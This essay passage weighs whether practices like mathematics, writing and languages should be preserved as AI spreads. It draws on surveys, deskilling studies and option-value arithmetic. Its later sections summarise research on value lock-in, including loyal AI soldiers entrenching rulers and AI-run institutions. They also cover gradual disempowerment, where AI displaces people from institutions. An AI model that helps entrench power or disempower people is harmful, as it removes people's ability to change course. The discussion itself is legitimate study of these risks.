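Other mathematicians are choosing not to use AI. Lazić, in *Where I stand on AI*, says that mathematics is not mathematics unless humans do it. He doesn't use AI in his research and won't referee papers written by a machine. He can follow these rules on his own, but he needs coauthors and journals that will accept them. *The AI dissenter viewpoint* argues that people need to believe they add something to their field, so many will not choose mathematics if AI becomes better than they are at finding new proofs. The practice could then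 shrink as people retired, even if no working mathematician left.

Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch, who teach at MIT, respect colleagues who decline to use AI, but they warn in *Mathematics of the Future* (2026) that "there is no button to opt out." One reason is that mathematicians build on each other's results. *Math after AI* (2026) discusses a proposal by Weinreich, an advocate of AI-free mathematics, to give papers written without AI more credit in promotion decisions. It is unclear whether such a paper could cite a theorem that someone else had found with AI. If it couldn't, AI-free mathematics would gradually become isolated from the rest of the subject, but if it could, its writers would depend on work they had chosen not to do themselves. *Math after AI* adds that anyone who cares about applications, as Archimedes and Gauss did, can't ignore what AI discovers. That is a good reason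 for the profession as a whole to use AI, but not for Lazić to use it if what he values is doing the work.

Many mathematicians welcome the change. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, hopes that AI will keep people from getting stuck on the first conjecture they can't prove, so that they can ask deeper questions and work across several fields. His main historical example is the classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry. Daniel Gorenstein announced a programme to classify them in 1972 and declared it complete in 1983, though one difficult case took another two decades. Even without AI, solving the famous problem cooled much of the interest in the subject, although rich questions remained. Calegari wants departments to hire people who return to neglected lines of research.

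People who stay might want others to leave problems unsolved so that humans can solve them first, or they might want help to go on learning and understanding. András Juhász of Oxford, writing in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), supports giving that help but rejects preserving unsolved problems merely to protect a familiar way of working. This seems fair to an engineer waiting for a theorem, but it is harder on some mathematicians than on others. Gowers describes a range from people who seek understanding in order to solve problems to people who solve problems in order to understand, and he puts himself among those whom the medallists' letter seemed to call wrong. People who seek understanding mainly to solve problems lose more when a machine solves them first.

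Several proposals would reduce the competitive pressure by changing what the profession rewards. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) would give a new and compelling "motivated explanation" the kind of credit that new proofs have received. When hiring, Etingof and Gerovitch would rely less on papers and more on talks, discussion and oral examinations. In the example with ten applicants, tripling the number of theorems would then do much less for anyone's chances, though everybody could still use AI. AI may soon write excellent explanations too, so oral examinations will probably last longer than explanations as a test of what a person understands.

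Someone would still have to pay for all this. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) summarises Po-Shen Loh's argument that the public needs human mathematicians to steer the machines towards human ends, and that only research keeps the necessary skills sharp. It also reports that Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July and then joined OpenAI to work on AI safety, expects AI to be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years. If he is right, departments will have to train people to supervise machines that are better at mathematics than they are. *Lessons from Chess* (2026) is more hopeful about public support, because AI has made people curious about mathematics. But it warns that if mathematicians ignore AI or keep declaring their subject dead, departments will fill up with old people reminiscing about better days.

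Students at the California Institute of Technology reached a small-scale compromise. In August they announced a "Mathathon", in which 100 teams would use AI to attack open problems. Anthropic promised $1 million in computing credits, and OpenAI matched it. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that about 2,000 mathematicians signed a letter against the event, and about as many people applied to compete or judge. Terence Tao and the Caltech professor Sergei Gukov brought the two sides together. Mayla Ward, a graduate student who had signed the letter, suggested looking for new proofs of old results instead. Under the new plan, teams would work for 40 hours, and some would then spend two months revising their work with mentors. By then both AI companies had dropped out and other sponsors had taken over.

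The students kept the AI and changed the task, which suggests an option for the mathematics department in the third case. The department could use AI to look for new theorems, while its doctoral students learned by finding shorter proofs of old ones. But nobody's salary depended on the Mathathon. A department has to decide whom to hire, and people may disagree about that even if they agree about the purpose of mathematics.

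### Can anyone guarantee that a culture survives?

Political philosophers have had a similar argument about minority cultures. In *The Politics of Recognition* (1992), the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor defended the aim behind Quebec's language laws. One law kept French speakers and immigrants from sending their children to English-language schools, and another required businesses with more than fifty employees to operate in French. Taylor pointed out that such laws are meant to ensure that there will be French speakers in later generations, as well as to serve people who already speak French. He thought a liberal society could pursue this goal as long as it protected basic rights, such as free speech and a fair trial, and respected people who didn't share it.

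Jürgen Habermas replied in an essay published alongside Taylor's in 1994 that nobody can conserve a culture the way ecologists conserve a species, because a culture, unlike a species, continues only if each generation examines it and finds it worth continuing. A state can make this possible. But if it guaranteed that the culture would continue, people would not be free to reject it, and their acceptance would mean very little.

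Habermas's reply is convincing for adults who know the practice, but less so for children, who can't say yes to something nobody has shown them. If schools stop teaching pupils to find proofs, a child born next year may grow up without practising mathematics, but won't have rejected it. So the people who stay can reasonably ask the rest of society to keep offering the practice to newcomers, even if they can't demand that newcomers keep it up.

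Taylor could answer that an offer is not enough when the alternative is much more convenient. Most of the continent spoke English, so French might have declined even if every school had offered it. Likewise, offering to teach students to find proofs may not be enough when a proof takes a student a week and an AI a minute. A department could require students to find proofs unaided in their first year and let them choose after that. This limits their freedom for a year, but they will then know what they are giving up if they choose to use AI.

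### The right to leave

In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), Chandran Kukathas argues that governments should tolerate groups with strict customs, even illiberal ones, provided that their members are free to leave. He doesn't think any authority should be responsible for making these groups more liberal internally. On his view, a village that banned AI wouldn't have to justify the ban to outsiders, as long as nobody stopped its people from moving away.

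Susan Moller Okin objected in 2002 that the freedom to leave can be useless to the people who need it most. Many traditional groups give girls less schooling than boys, marry them young and teach them that their place is at home. A sixteen-year-old girl with no money and no friends outside the village is free to leave only in the sense that nobody physically stops her. Okin also thought it unfair to make her choose between fair treatment and everyone she loves, since she may want to stay and change the rules.

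AI could make it much easier to leave a practice. A private assistant could tell a girl who wants to leave her village which colleges offer scholarships, and help her write to one. An assistant controlled by the village elders could hide the same information. People who want to stay can't fairly ask for an assistant that hides it, even if they fear that making it easier to leave will lead more and more people to follow. A practice that survives only because its members can't leave has a weak claim to survive. But if most members want to stay and would leave only because others are leaving, they have good reason to seek an agreement, and an assistant could help them reach one.

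People who want to live without AI also need a realistic way to opt out. Being allowed to refuse it means little if every employer and school expects them to use it.

### Many communities side by side

Nozick doubted that any single society could be best for people as different as Ludwig Wittgenstein and Elizabeth Taylor, so he proposed a framework in which people may found, join and leave communities as they like. A community may have strict internal rules, but it may not force anyone to belong. Under this framework, some mathematicians could live among colleagues who find proofs unaided while others work with AI, and people who want radical enhancement could live with others who have chosen it.

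The proposal works best when communities can leave one another alone, but they often compete for the same land, teachers and money. Suppose two communities start with equal incomes. One refuses AI and grows by 2% a year, while the other adopts it and grows by 10%. After twenty years the first community is almost 50% richer than it was, but its income is less than a quarter of the second's. If its members have to bid against their neighbours for houses, they may have to leave even though their own community never failed them. The danger is greater if people gradually become unnecessary to the wider economy, which researchers call gradual disempowerment.

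The Amish, a Christian group whose congregations decide which technologies to accept, show that a community can stay out of such a race for a long time. More than 400,000 of them live in North America, and their numbers are growing. But they have large families, and most of their children choose to join the church as adults. They also sell goods to their neighbours and rely on a government that protects their property. A mathematics department has to recruit students who could easily go elsewhere, and most of its money comes from outside.

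Nozick's framework can't provide a practice with new participants. It would allow the last thirty people who care about a branch of number theory to move to the same town, but nobody would have a duty to join them.

### What the public wants to keep human

Practices that can't survive competition usually need public support, so it matters what the public thinks is worth keeping. In *Performance or Principle* (2025), Simon Friis and James Riley surveyed 2,357 American adults, matched to census figures, who each rated ten occupations from a set of 940. With AI as it was then, people supported automating 30% of the occupations. When Friis and Riley described an AI that did the work better and more cheaply than humans, that figure rose to 58%. But for 12% of the occupations, including work in caregiving, therapy and spiritual leadership, people found automation morally repugnant however well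 the AI performed.

Some of the resistance in the survey was therefore about quality and cost, and would presumably fade as AI improved, but even then people did not support automating 42% of the occupations. This offers the mathematicians little reassurance, since the public's firmest objections concern care and faith more than the pursuit of knowledge. But Friis and Riley asked about jobs, which people may judge by their results, so someone who is happy to let AI do an accountant's work might still want children to learn arithmetic.

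In June 2025, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults about AI's effect on human abilities. Of these, 53% expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, while 16% expected it to make them better. For forming meaningful relationships, the figures were 50% and 5%. Almost three-quarters thought AI should play no part in advising people about their faith. The survey predates the events of 2026, and what people tell a pollster is only a rough guide to what they will do, since someone who objects to religious advice from AI might still ask a chatbot for comfort.

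Education Week reported in September 2026 that New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest school districts in the United States, had announced bans on student use of generative AI. New York's covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's is a moratorium for all students. Such a ban works like the helmet rule. A pupil who writes her own essay no longer has to compete with classmates who hand in AI-written ones, and her parents don't have to be the only ones who say no. A district can also defend the ban by pointing to what children learn from writing, without claiming that people who write unaided live better lives.

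Schools can enforce such rules much more easily in a classroom than at home, where a pupil may have a phone and no supervision. The bans also stop pupils from using AI in ways that might help them, such as having a difficult passage explained. New York's rule fits Habermas's argument fairly well, because children practise writing before they are old enough to decide how much of it to give up. Los Angeles's rule is harder to justify for its oldest students, who will soon apply for jobs alongside people whose districts taught them to use AI.

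## Can an abandoned practice be recovered?

When nobody knows which choice is better, it helps to ask which mistake people could undo. This often matters more than whether a choice favours the old or the new. A pupil whose school bans AI can start using it when she leaves, but one who never learns to write unaided may find that much harder to fix at thirty. Even someone who loves letter writing has little to fear from a year without it if people can easily take it up again. But if the practice would be hard to recover, someone who finds letters dull still has a reason to hesitate.

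### The value of deciding later

Economists first worked this out for wilderness. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered wilderness that people can develop now or later but can't restore afterwards. If people will learn more about what the wilderness is worth, leaving it alone for now has an extra value, called option value, that a simple forecast of costs and benefits leaves out. Economists often call it "quasi-option value" because they also use "option value" for a related idea about people's dislike of risk. The OECD gives three conditions for it: uncertainty, an irreversible step, and a chance to learn more before taking it.

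The same reasoning applies to a practice. Suppose a society must decide whether to keep training people to find proofs unaided. The training costs 10 in each of two periods. The practice has a 0.3 chance of being worth 50 in the second period, and otherwise it is worth nothing. People will know which by the start of that period.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to keeping it for both periods | 0.3 × 50 − 10 − 10 | −5 |
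| Keep it now and decide later | 0.3 × (50 − 10) − 10 | +2 |
| Drop it for good | – | 0 |

Someone who considered only two options, keeping the practice for both periods or dropping it, would drop it. The chance to decide later is worth 7, which is enough to make keeping the practice at first the better choice. This calculation adds no value for the practice's age.

Suppose that people who drop the practice can restore it later at a cost of *R*. They will do so only if it proves valuable, so dropping it now has an expected value of 0.3 × (50 − 10 − *R*). This is more than the 2 expected from keeping it if *R* is below about 33, because the expected cost of restoring the practice, 0.3*R*, is then less than the certain cost of 10 for keeping it.

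A small group may also be enough to keep the option open. If it costs 2 for a handful of people to carry on the practice in the first period, and 15 to expand it again, the result is 0.3 × (50 − 10 − 15) − 2 = 5.5, which is better than keeping everyone at it. A country that wants to be able to return to human proof may need only a few good departments.

If nobody will know more in the second period than they do now, waiting has no option value and the 10 paid to wait is wasted. A defender of the practice who asks for another ten years should therefore be able to say what people might learn in that time.

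### Who will judge the result?

These sums assume that people will notice if the practice turns out to be worth 50. They often would with wilderness. If a chemist finds that a rare plant cures a disease, people who never cared about the plant will be glad it survived. The internal goods of a practice are harder to notice from outside, as MacIntyre argued.

Suppose restoring the practice would subtract 25 from the benefit. Dropping it now then has an expected value of 0.3 × 15 = 4.5, which is better than keeping it. But if people who have lived without the practice recognise its value only one time in three, the probability that they restore it falls from 0.3 to 0.1, and the expected value falls to 1.5, which is worse than keeping it, though they would never find this out.

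People who keep a practice aren't neutral judges either. After twenty years of training, they may rate it at 50 regardless of its worth, since people tend to grow fond of what they have chosen. Apparent learning in the second period may only be a change of taste, and the arithmetic treats both the same way. The problem is worst for radical enhancement, which may be what Paul calls a transformative experience. For ordinary practices, a society can reduce the problem by having some people continue while others stop, and by listening especially to those who have lived both ways for a while.

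The numbers are guesses too. If the chance that the practice proves valuable were 0.2 instead of 0.3, keeping it now and deciding later would yield −2. The calculation is most useful for showing which facts matter, including how hard it is to restore a practice, which depends partly on how people lose skills.

### Losing a skill

Doctors have studied this most closely. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes three terms that Berzin and Topol introduced. Deskilling is losing an ability someone already had. Never-skilling is failing to develop an ability because AI did the work that would have built it. Mis-skilling is learning it wrongly by absorbing the AI's errors. According to *AI as Teammate* (2026), deskilling is in principle the simplest to reverse, because people can go back to practising. It is also the easiest to spot, because they used to perform better.

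The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from Poland. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four centres that began using AI in late 2021 to help find adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. The centres used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had been practising for almost 28 years on average. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards, and only four of the doctors improved.

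AI may not have caused the fall in adenoma detection, because the researchers did not assign doctors at random to work with or without it, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and did almost twice as many colonoscopies as before. Busier doctors with different patients might have found fewer adenomas anyway. Budzyń and colleagues still found a fall after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long doctors spent looking. The centres with the highest detection rates beforehand also saw the largest falls, which could partly be a return to normal after a good spell. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

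Even with the AI switched on, doctors at the Polish centres found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier. Unless the AI was little help, this also suggests that lost skill was not the only cause of the decline.

A later trial in Norway found no deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before using AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and fell to 36.3% after they stopped using it, but there was no lasting gain after adjustment for differences between patients.

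Mori worked on both studies, so they don't come from rival research groups. The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out deskilling. Its margin of error for the experienced doctors allows a fall of about five percentage points, and some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 20 colonoscopies in the last phase. But it measured performance after the AI was removed, which matters more for recovery. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so their results can't show whether a few months without it would have restored their old performance.

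### Never learning it

A person who never had a skill can't get it back by returning to old habits. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several tasks at once. They gave everyone up to 35 minutes for two small programming jobs. Half, chosen at random, had access to an AI assistant that could write the complete answer. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

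The programmers with AI scored about 4 points lower out of 27, on average, than those without it, and didn't finish significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI had made more mistakes and had to fix them. The typical programmer in that group ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group.

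How people used the assistant seemed to matter a lot. Four programmers who had it write everything finished quickest, in 19.5 minutes, and averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the more curious ones may have learned more with either approach. The experiment took about an hour, while learning a profession takes years. Still, the results fit Gowers's experience with Fermat's Last Theorem at 11.

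AI may also make people less willing to struggle. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people. AI helped them in the short term with tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension, but once they had to work without it, they did worse and were more likely to give up. Liu and colleagues suspect that people come to expect immediate answers. If the drop in persistence lasts, it would make any practice harder to restore, because a beginner has to put up with being bad at it.

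The evidence from schools is growing quickly but is still limited. AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a Stanford review published in November, covers 52 studies that can establish cause, up from 20 in March. Only five of the new studies of tools for students took place in American schools. Schwartz (2026), in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, reports that students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently. In the review's earlier edition, Fesler, Martinez and colleagues (2026) found that students did better while they had AI but had mixed results on tests without it.

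The economist David Deming is more hopeful. In *The education of an AI skeptic* (2026), he counts 49 of the 75 studies he read, most of them randomised trials, as broadly positive, 16 as mixed or null and 10 as negative. The proportions were almost the same among the 14 studies with plans published in advance, so he doubts that researchers are hiding bad results. Such counts need care, though. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, describes an audit of 39 papers that pool the results of many studies of AI in education. All 39 were positive, and the auditors found serious flaws in them that peer reviewers had missed.

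Deming thinks AI harms students when it thinks and writes for them, and helps when they think first and then use it as a tutor or critic. He also describes a course at Brown University that supposedly banned AI, where students averaged 96% on a take-home exam and 49% on the supervised final. The two exams may have differed in difficulty, and many students dropped out in between, but it is hard to believe the take-home score measured what the class knew.

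This suggests that the order of learning matters. Someone who wrote letters for thirty years and then stopped for five will probably be rusty for a few weeks after starting again, while someone who has never written one needs a teacher, patience and a reason to learn. *Flight rules for clinical AI* accordingly suggests that hospitals might restrict trainees' access to AI until they have basic competence. A whole practice is in danger when the people who learned it before AI retire. A profession could look healthy for decades because its older members still know what to do when the AI is wrong, but once they leave, there could be nobody able to teach their successors.

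### Practices that came back

People have sometimes restored practices after much longer gaps. Hebrew is the most famous case. Jews stopped speaking it as an everyday language about 1,800 years ago, but went on praying, studying and writing in it. Eliezer Ben-Yehuda, who settled in Jerusalem in 1881, raised his son to speak only Hebrew. Schools began teaching in it, and immigrants from many countries needed a common language. Millions of people now speak it. Linguists still argue about how much modern Hebrew is the same language as the old one, because its new speakers brought habits from Yiddish and other European languages.

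Cornish was harder to revive than Hebrew. It died out as a community language by about 1800, and enthusiasts began to revive it a century later from medieval plays and other texts. Today a few hundred people speak it fluently. The revivalists had fewer texts to work from, and everybody in Cornwall already spoke English, so Cornish didn't solve a practical problem for its new speakers as Hebrew had. A practice that people have handed to AI would be more like Cornish, because the AI would still be available to do the job.

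Craftspeople have rebuilt lost skills too. Makers largely stopped building harpsichords around 1800, once musicians preferred the piano. When makers started again about a century later, many gave the instruments heavy frames like a piano's. After the Second World War, Frank Hubbard and William Dowd studied old harpsichords in museums and built lighter ones modeled on them. They could correct the earlier revival makers' mistakes because original instruments had survived.

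A single living expert is sometimes enough to recover a practice. By the 1970s, Hawaiians no longer knew how to cross the ocean without instruments, but a few navigators still practised a related tradition in Micronesia. One of them, Mau Piailug, guided a canoe from Hawaii to Tahiti in 1976 and later taught Hawaiians to navigate this way. This is the cheap option from the worked example, although nobody had planned it.

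### What an archive leaves out

Records fail when the people who wrote them didn't know which details mattered. In the 2000s, American engineers tried to make more Fogbank, a secret material for nuclear warheads that their predecessors had stopped producing years before. They followed the old process, but the material came out wrong. The original recipe had depended on an impurity that nobody had known was important, and the new plant's better cleaning removed it.

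The sociologist Harry Collins found something similar in 1974 among scientists trying to build a new type of laser. None had managed it from published papers alone. Those who succeeded had all been in touch with somebody who already had a working laser.

Archives of mathematics and letters mostly preserve finished work. A library of proofs contains almost none of the failed attempts through which mathematicians learned to find them, and a collection of condolence letters leaves out the drafts their writers threw away. Anyone who wants to preserve a practice should therefore record people at work, including their mistakes and their teachers' corrections.

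Unlike a book, an AI teacher using such records could watch a student's attempt, notice where it went wrong and set an easier problem. AI that can prove theorems can also demonstrate techniques that no living person uses, so restoring a skill may become easier as AI improves. But the teacher would have to hold back answers, which the programmers' assistant did not do, and it could teach only what it had learned from the records or worked out for itself.

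Even a thousand well-taught students would have only the skill of mathematics and wouldn't yet have restored it as a practice in MacIntyre's sense. The practice would begin again when they read one another's proofs, disagreed about which were beautiful and changed the standards they had been taught. The early teachers of modern Hebrew also took their standards from books, and their pupils soon spoke in ways not found in those books. So an archive and an AI teacher together can preserve a description of a practice and perhaps the skill, but people have to restart the practice themselves.

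Some losses are permanent even if the practice is recovered. Two friends who resume a thirty-year correspondence after letting it lapse cannot go back and write the letters from the missing years.

### The price of waiting

Some alignment researchers conclude from this that AI should generally give people the time and safety to work out what they want, and avoid closing off options in the meantime. People, rather than competing companies, would decide when and how AI takes part in their moral thinking. Manheim's rule about rolling back changes has a similar aim. This policy is attractive because people who disagree about letters, proofs or enhancement can all accept it for now.

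People still have to make hard choices, because nobody can keep every option open. A letter writer who spends her evenings keeping in practice just in case can't spend them learning the piano. Keeping an option open may also harm other people. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by about 8 percentage points. If a hospital switches the AI off every Friday to keep its doctors in practice, and that figure holds there, about 8 in every 100 Friday patients will leave with an adenoma that the AI would have helped to find. The Norwegian results suggest that the difference would be smaller with experienced doctors. The hospital could also have doctors practise on recorded examinations, where no patient is at risk.

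Delay does the most harm when people die waiting. In a 2005 fable, Bostrom described a dragon, representing ageing, that eats thousands of people a day while officials put off building the weapon that could kill it. A person of 85 who hopes for a treatment that would radically extend healthy life may die before a careful society finishes deliberating, which makes waiting an irreversible choice for them.

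A variation on the earlier calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a permanent treatment has a 0.6 chance of being worth 100 to someone and a 0.4 chance of being worth −100, compared with never having it. Doctors will know which in five years. Taking it now has an expected value of 60 − 40 = 20. Waiting has an expected value of 60, because the person will take it only if it would benefit them. If there is a chance *d* that they die first, the value of waiting falls to 60 × (1 − *d*). This is more than 20 as long as *d* is below two-thirds, so most healthy people should wait.

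Someone who is already very ill has less to lose. If they would lose only 20 from the bad outcome, taking the treatment now yields 60 − 8 = 52, and waiting is worse once their chance of dying first exceeds about 13%. A single waiting period would be too short for some people and too long for others. An AI that advised both patients to wait would be giving the second one bad advice.

The calculation also assumes that doctors will know more in five years, which will be true only if some people have had the treatment by then. If every patient waits for better evidence, there won't be any, and a pause meant to be temporary could become permanent. Very ill volunteers have the best reason to go first, but doctors may learn little from them about how the treatment affects a healthy 30-year-old.

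## When does preservation lock values in, and when does change let them drift?

A society that pauses a change until it knows more usually means to decide later. But over centuries, whoever enforces the pause could become too powerful to overrule, and the society would lose the ability to decide differently. This would be value lock-in, where one set of values persists for a very long time and is hard to alter. The opposite danger is value drift, in which values change in ways that nobody chose or would endorse on reflection. An AI that protects old practices often risks lock-in, and one that helps people leave them often risks drift, but either can also risk the opposite danger.

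### How AI could make values permanent

Rulers have often tried to fix a society's values permanently, and they have always failed. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that this could change once AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They call a feature of the future locked in at a given moment if people could not have predicted it before then and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. They point out that this definition covers both a society that has settled its values after careful thought and one that has rashly forbidden itself to reconsider them.

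Their argument starts with how values are stored. Writing preserves people's values only roughly, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a technology invented since then. A future institution could store a whole AI that had spent years discussing values with the institution's founders, and consult it about new cases.

Computers can also avoid the small errors that build up when people hand down a story. Suppose each copy of a stored digit has a 1% chance of changing by accident in a year, independently of the others. If the institution keeps three copies and goes by the majority, the chance of a wrong digit falls to about 1 in 3,400. With five copies, it is about 1 in 100,000. The institution can then repair the damaged copies before the next year begins. Copies in one building could all burn together, so the institution would spread them around the world.

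An exact record is little use if the goals of the AI systems that act on it change, which might happen because they have to keep learning about the world. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that before an important decision, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original AI, whose goals have had no chance to drift, and tell it only what it needs to know. The institution could also brief several copies differently and have them debate. A very cautious institution could also keep its AI systems away from any philosophy that might change their goals, or stop technological progress altogether.

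They then go through what has upset governments in the past.

| Source of change | Example | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Defeat in war ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years | A world government or a single dominant power |
| Ageing and death | New leaders took communist countries in new directions | Much longer lives, or AI that never ages |
| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | A lead so large that no invention lets a rival catch up |
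| Rebellion | Soldiers join a coup or refuse to stop one | AI soldiers and police that stay loyal |

Ageing may do little to limit how long dictators rule. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer without ageing. Loyal machines probably matter most, because even the most brutal rulers have so far needed many people to carry out their orders.

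They claim only that such an institution is feasible, and leave open how likely anyone is to build one. It would need AI that reliably pursues the goals people give it, which nobody yet knows how to make, and it would need to have no serious rival. They also admit that they can't rule out every way the AI's goals might shift. They are most confident about a society that stays on Earth and gives up growth and invention, since little would happen there to test its values. A world government that wanted to protect chess could do so by these means, though a chess federation could not.

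### How much could this century settle?

The philosopher William MacAskill builds on this work in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), where he disputes the view that the effects of present choices will fade over time, as those of most past choices have. History may be like a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but still ends up in one slot. He argues that much of the upheaval in history happened because people died, could not determine what their children would value, and kept facing new inventions and foreign rivals. All of these causes could disappear within a few decades of human-level AI.

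Besides institutions run by AI, MacAskill discusses people who live indefinitely. If Stalin could have copied his mind, he might have filled the government, the police and the army with copies of himself. Several groups could also each keep the territory they reached first for ever if defence became much easier than attack, as it might between distant stars.

Two of MacAskill's other mechanisms bear more directly on practices. First, people may one day choose their children's preferences, and will certainly choose those of the AI systems they build. If moral progress depends on young people reconsidering old customs, a generation that designs its successors to approve of those customs could end that progress, even without a dictator. Second, people may become able to make their own convictions permanent. MacAskill imagines a religious zealot who makes doubt impossible. A mathematician could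 likewise make it impossible to tire of proving theorems unaided, which would preserve the practice in at least one person.

MacAskill guesses that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes spread around their average. Suppose the long-run future will be worth either 0 or 100, with an even chance of each. The variance would fall by a third if events this century moved the chance of the good outcome either up to about 79% or down to about 21%. He expects most of the fall to come from events other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Someone who expects AI to develop slowly would guess a smaller fall.

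MacAskill also thinks that lock-in could begin with modest power. Leaders who are secure for ten years might use that time to secure the next twenty, and use those twenty to secure the next forty. Ten periods, each twice as long as the last, would total more than 10,000 years. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". But if each attempt had a 90% chance of success, the chance of ten successes in a row would be only about 35%. Leaders would have to get better at holding on to power each time. That is possible if they have superhuman advisers, but history gives little reason to expect it.

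### An assistant built in 1750

Slavery is a good test of whether an AI that protects existing practices would also protect existing mistakes. Suppose people in 1750, when slavery was legal in most of Europe's American colonies, had built a conservative AI. Its designers would have told it to respect long-established customs, avoid irreversible steps, and change the rules only by broad consensus, rather than to defend injustice.

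The AI might then have told a planter who wanted to free the people he enslaved that his neighbours would object, that his heirs would suffer, and that he could not reverse the decision. All of this would have been true. The AI would also have learned mostly from the writing of free people, because slaveholders seldom let enslaved people learn to write. In theory, Cohen's principle avoids this problem because it gives people no reason to keep an injustice. But the AI could have applied this exception only if it already recognised slavery as unjust, and most of the people who trained it did not.

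A neutral assistant would have done little better. It would have helped the planter free people if he asked, but it would also have helped his neighbour run a plantation more profitably. Whom the assistant served would have mattered more than its stance. If it had also served enslaved people, many of its users would have wanted to leave slavery.

Slavery ended partly because slaveholding societies could still be destabilized. In 1791 enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue rebelled, and in 1804 the victors founded Haiti. An army of machines that obeyed the slaveholders might have stopped them. It would also have let slaveholders ignore the abolitionists indefinitely.

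Nobody knows which of today's ordinary practices later generations will condemn, though factory farming is a common guess. An assistant that helps a family keep up its Sunday roast does little to lock in factory farming, because the grandchildren can still become vegetarians. The risk of lock-in is much greater if AI systems also write the school curriculum, advise the ministry of agriculture and help parents select for children who will never be troubled by factory farming.

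### Drifting off the road

The economist Robin Hanson fears that values are already drifting. *Our Big Oops* compares a culture to a car, which stays on the road only if the driver can steer quickly enough for the speed and the bends. Natural selection used to keep cultures on course. Three hundred years ago, there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, which changed slowly and differed a great deal. When one adopted harmful customs, war, famine or disease let its neighbours replace it.

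Hanson thinks this steering has failed. Nation states absorbed the peasant cultures, and national elites then came to share a single world culture. Cultures now rarely die because of peace and wealth. The world economy doubles in under twenty years, and people admire activists who change customs for reasons that have little to do with survival. Businesses still try many methods and drop the bad ones, but norms that everyone has to share can't easily improve this way.

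*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* restates a talk Hanson gave in 2024 and explains the biological comparison behind his argument. Hanson thinks evolution between species matters more than evolution within them, and that the same is true of cultures. On this view, a world with only one culture lacks the more important kind of evolution, however inventive its people are, just as a world with only one species would.

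His main example is falling birth rates. If they continue, he expects population, the economy and finally innovation to decline, while small religious groups with large families take over. He says the Amish have been doubling about every twenty years. At that rate, 400,000 people would become 8 billion in a little under 300 years.

People who have small families have usually chosen to, and many would endorse the choice on reflection, so this isn't value drift in the sense of change that nobody would endorse. Hanson is instead measuring whether a culture lasts. He replies that anyone who wants to achieve something through their descendants needs to have some. That is true, but practices can also spread by teaching. Catholic monks have taken vows of celibacy for some 1,500 years, and their orders survive because other people's children join them.

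A culture can also last without being good. Slavery existed in many successful societies for thousands of years, so the selection whose loss Hanson regrets did not reliably remove it. He admits that bringing back war, poverty and disease to restore that selection would be terrible. His argument is more persuasive as a warning about losing variety. If everyone gives up a practice at the same time, nobody will still be following it to show what was lost.

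### When institutions no longer need people

Institutions may also drift away from people's values even when those values barely change. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies, cultures and governments have served people partly because they depended on people to function. AI could gradually replace people as workers, officials, artists and even companions, without any AI plotting to seize power. Each loss would make the next more likely. For example, people who earn less have less influence over politics, and governments with less to fear from them may do less to protect their incomes.

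David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, explained the political part in an interview with Wiblin. He said that "life can only get so bad when you're needed," and he thinks Western states have treated their citizens well for the past two or three centuries because they needed people to work and fight.

The same thing could happen to a practice. A government may fund mathematics departments partly because it wants engineers and codebreakers. Once AI does that work, the funding depends on officials who value mathematics for other reasons. The government could then cut the funding even if nobody cared less about mathematics than before.

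The evidence from oil-rich monarchies around the Persian Gulf is mixed. Their governments rely mainly on oil revenue, so they have not needed to tax their citizens heavily. They have paid them generously but given them little say in politics. Pensioners in democracies do better even though few of them work, but they can vote.

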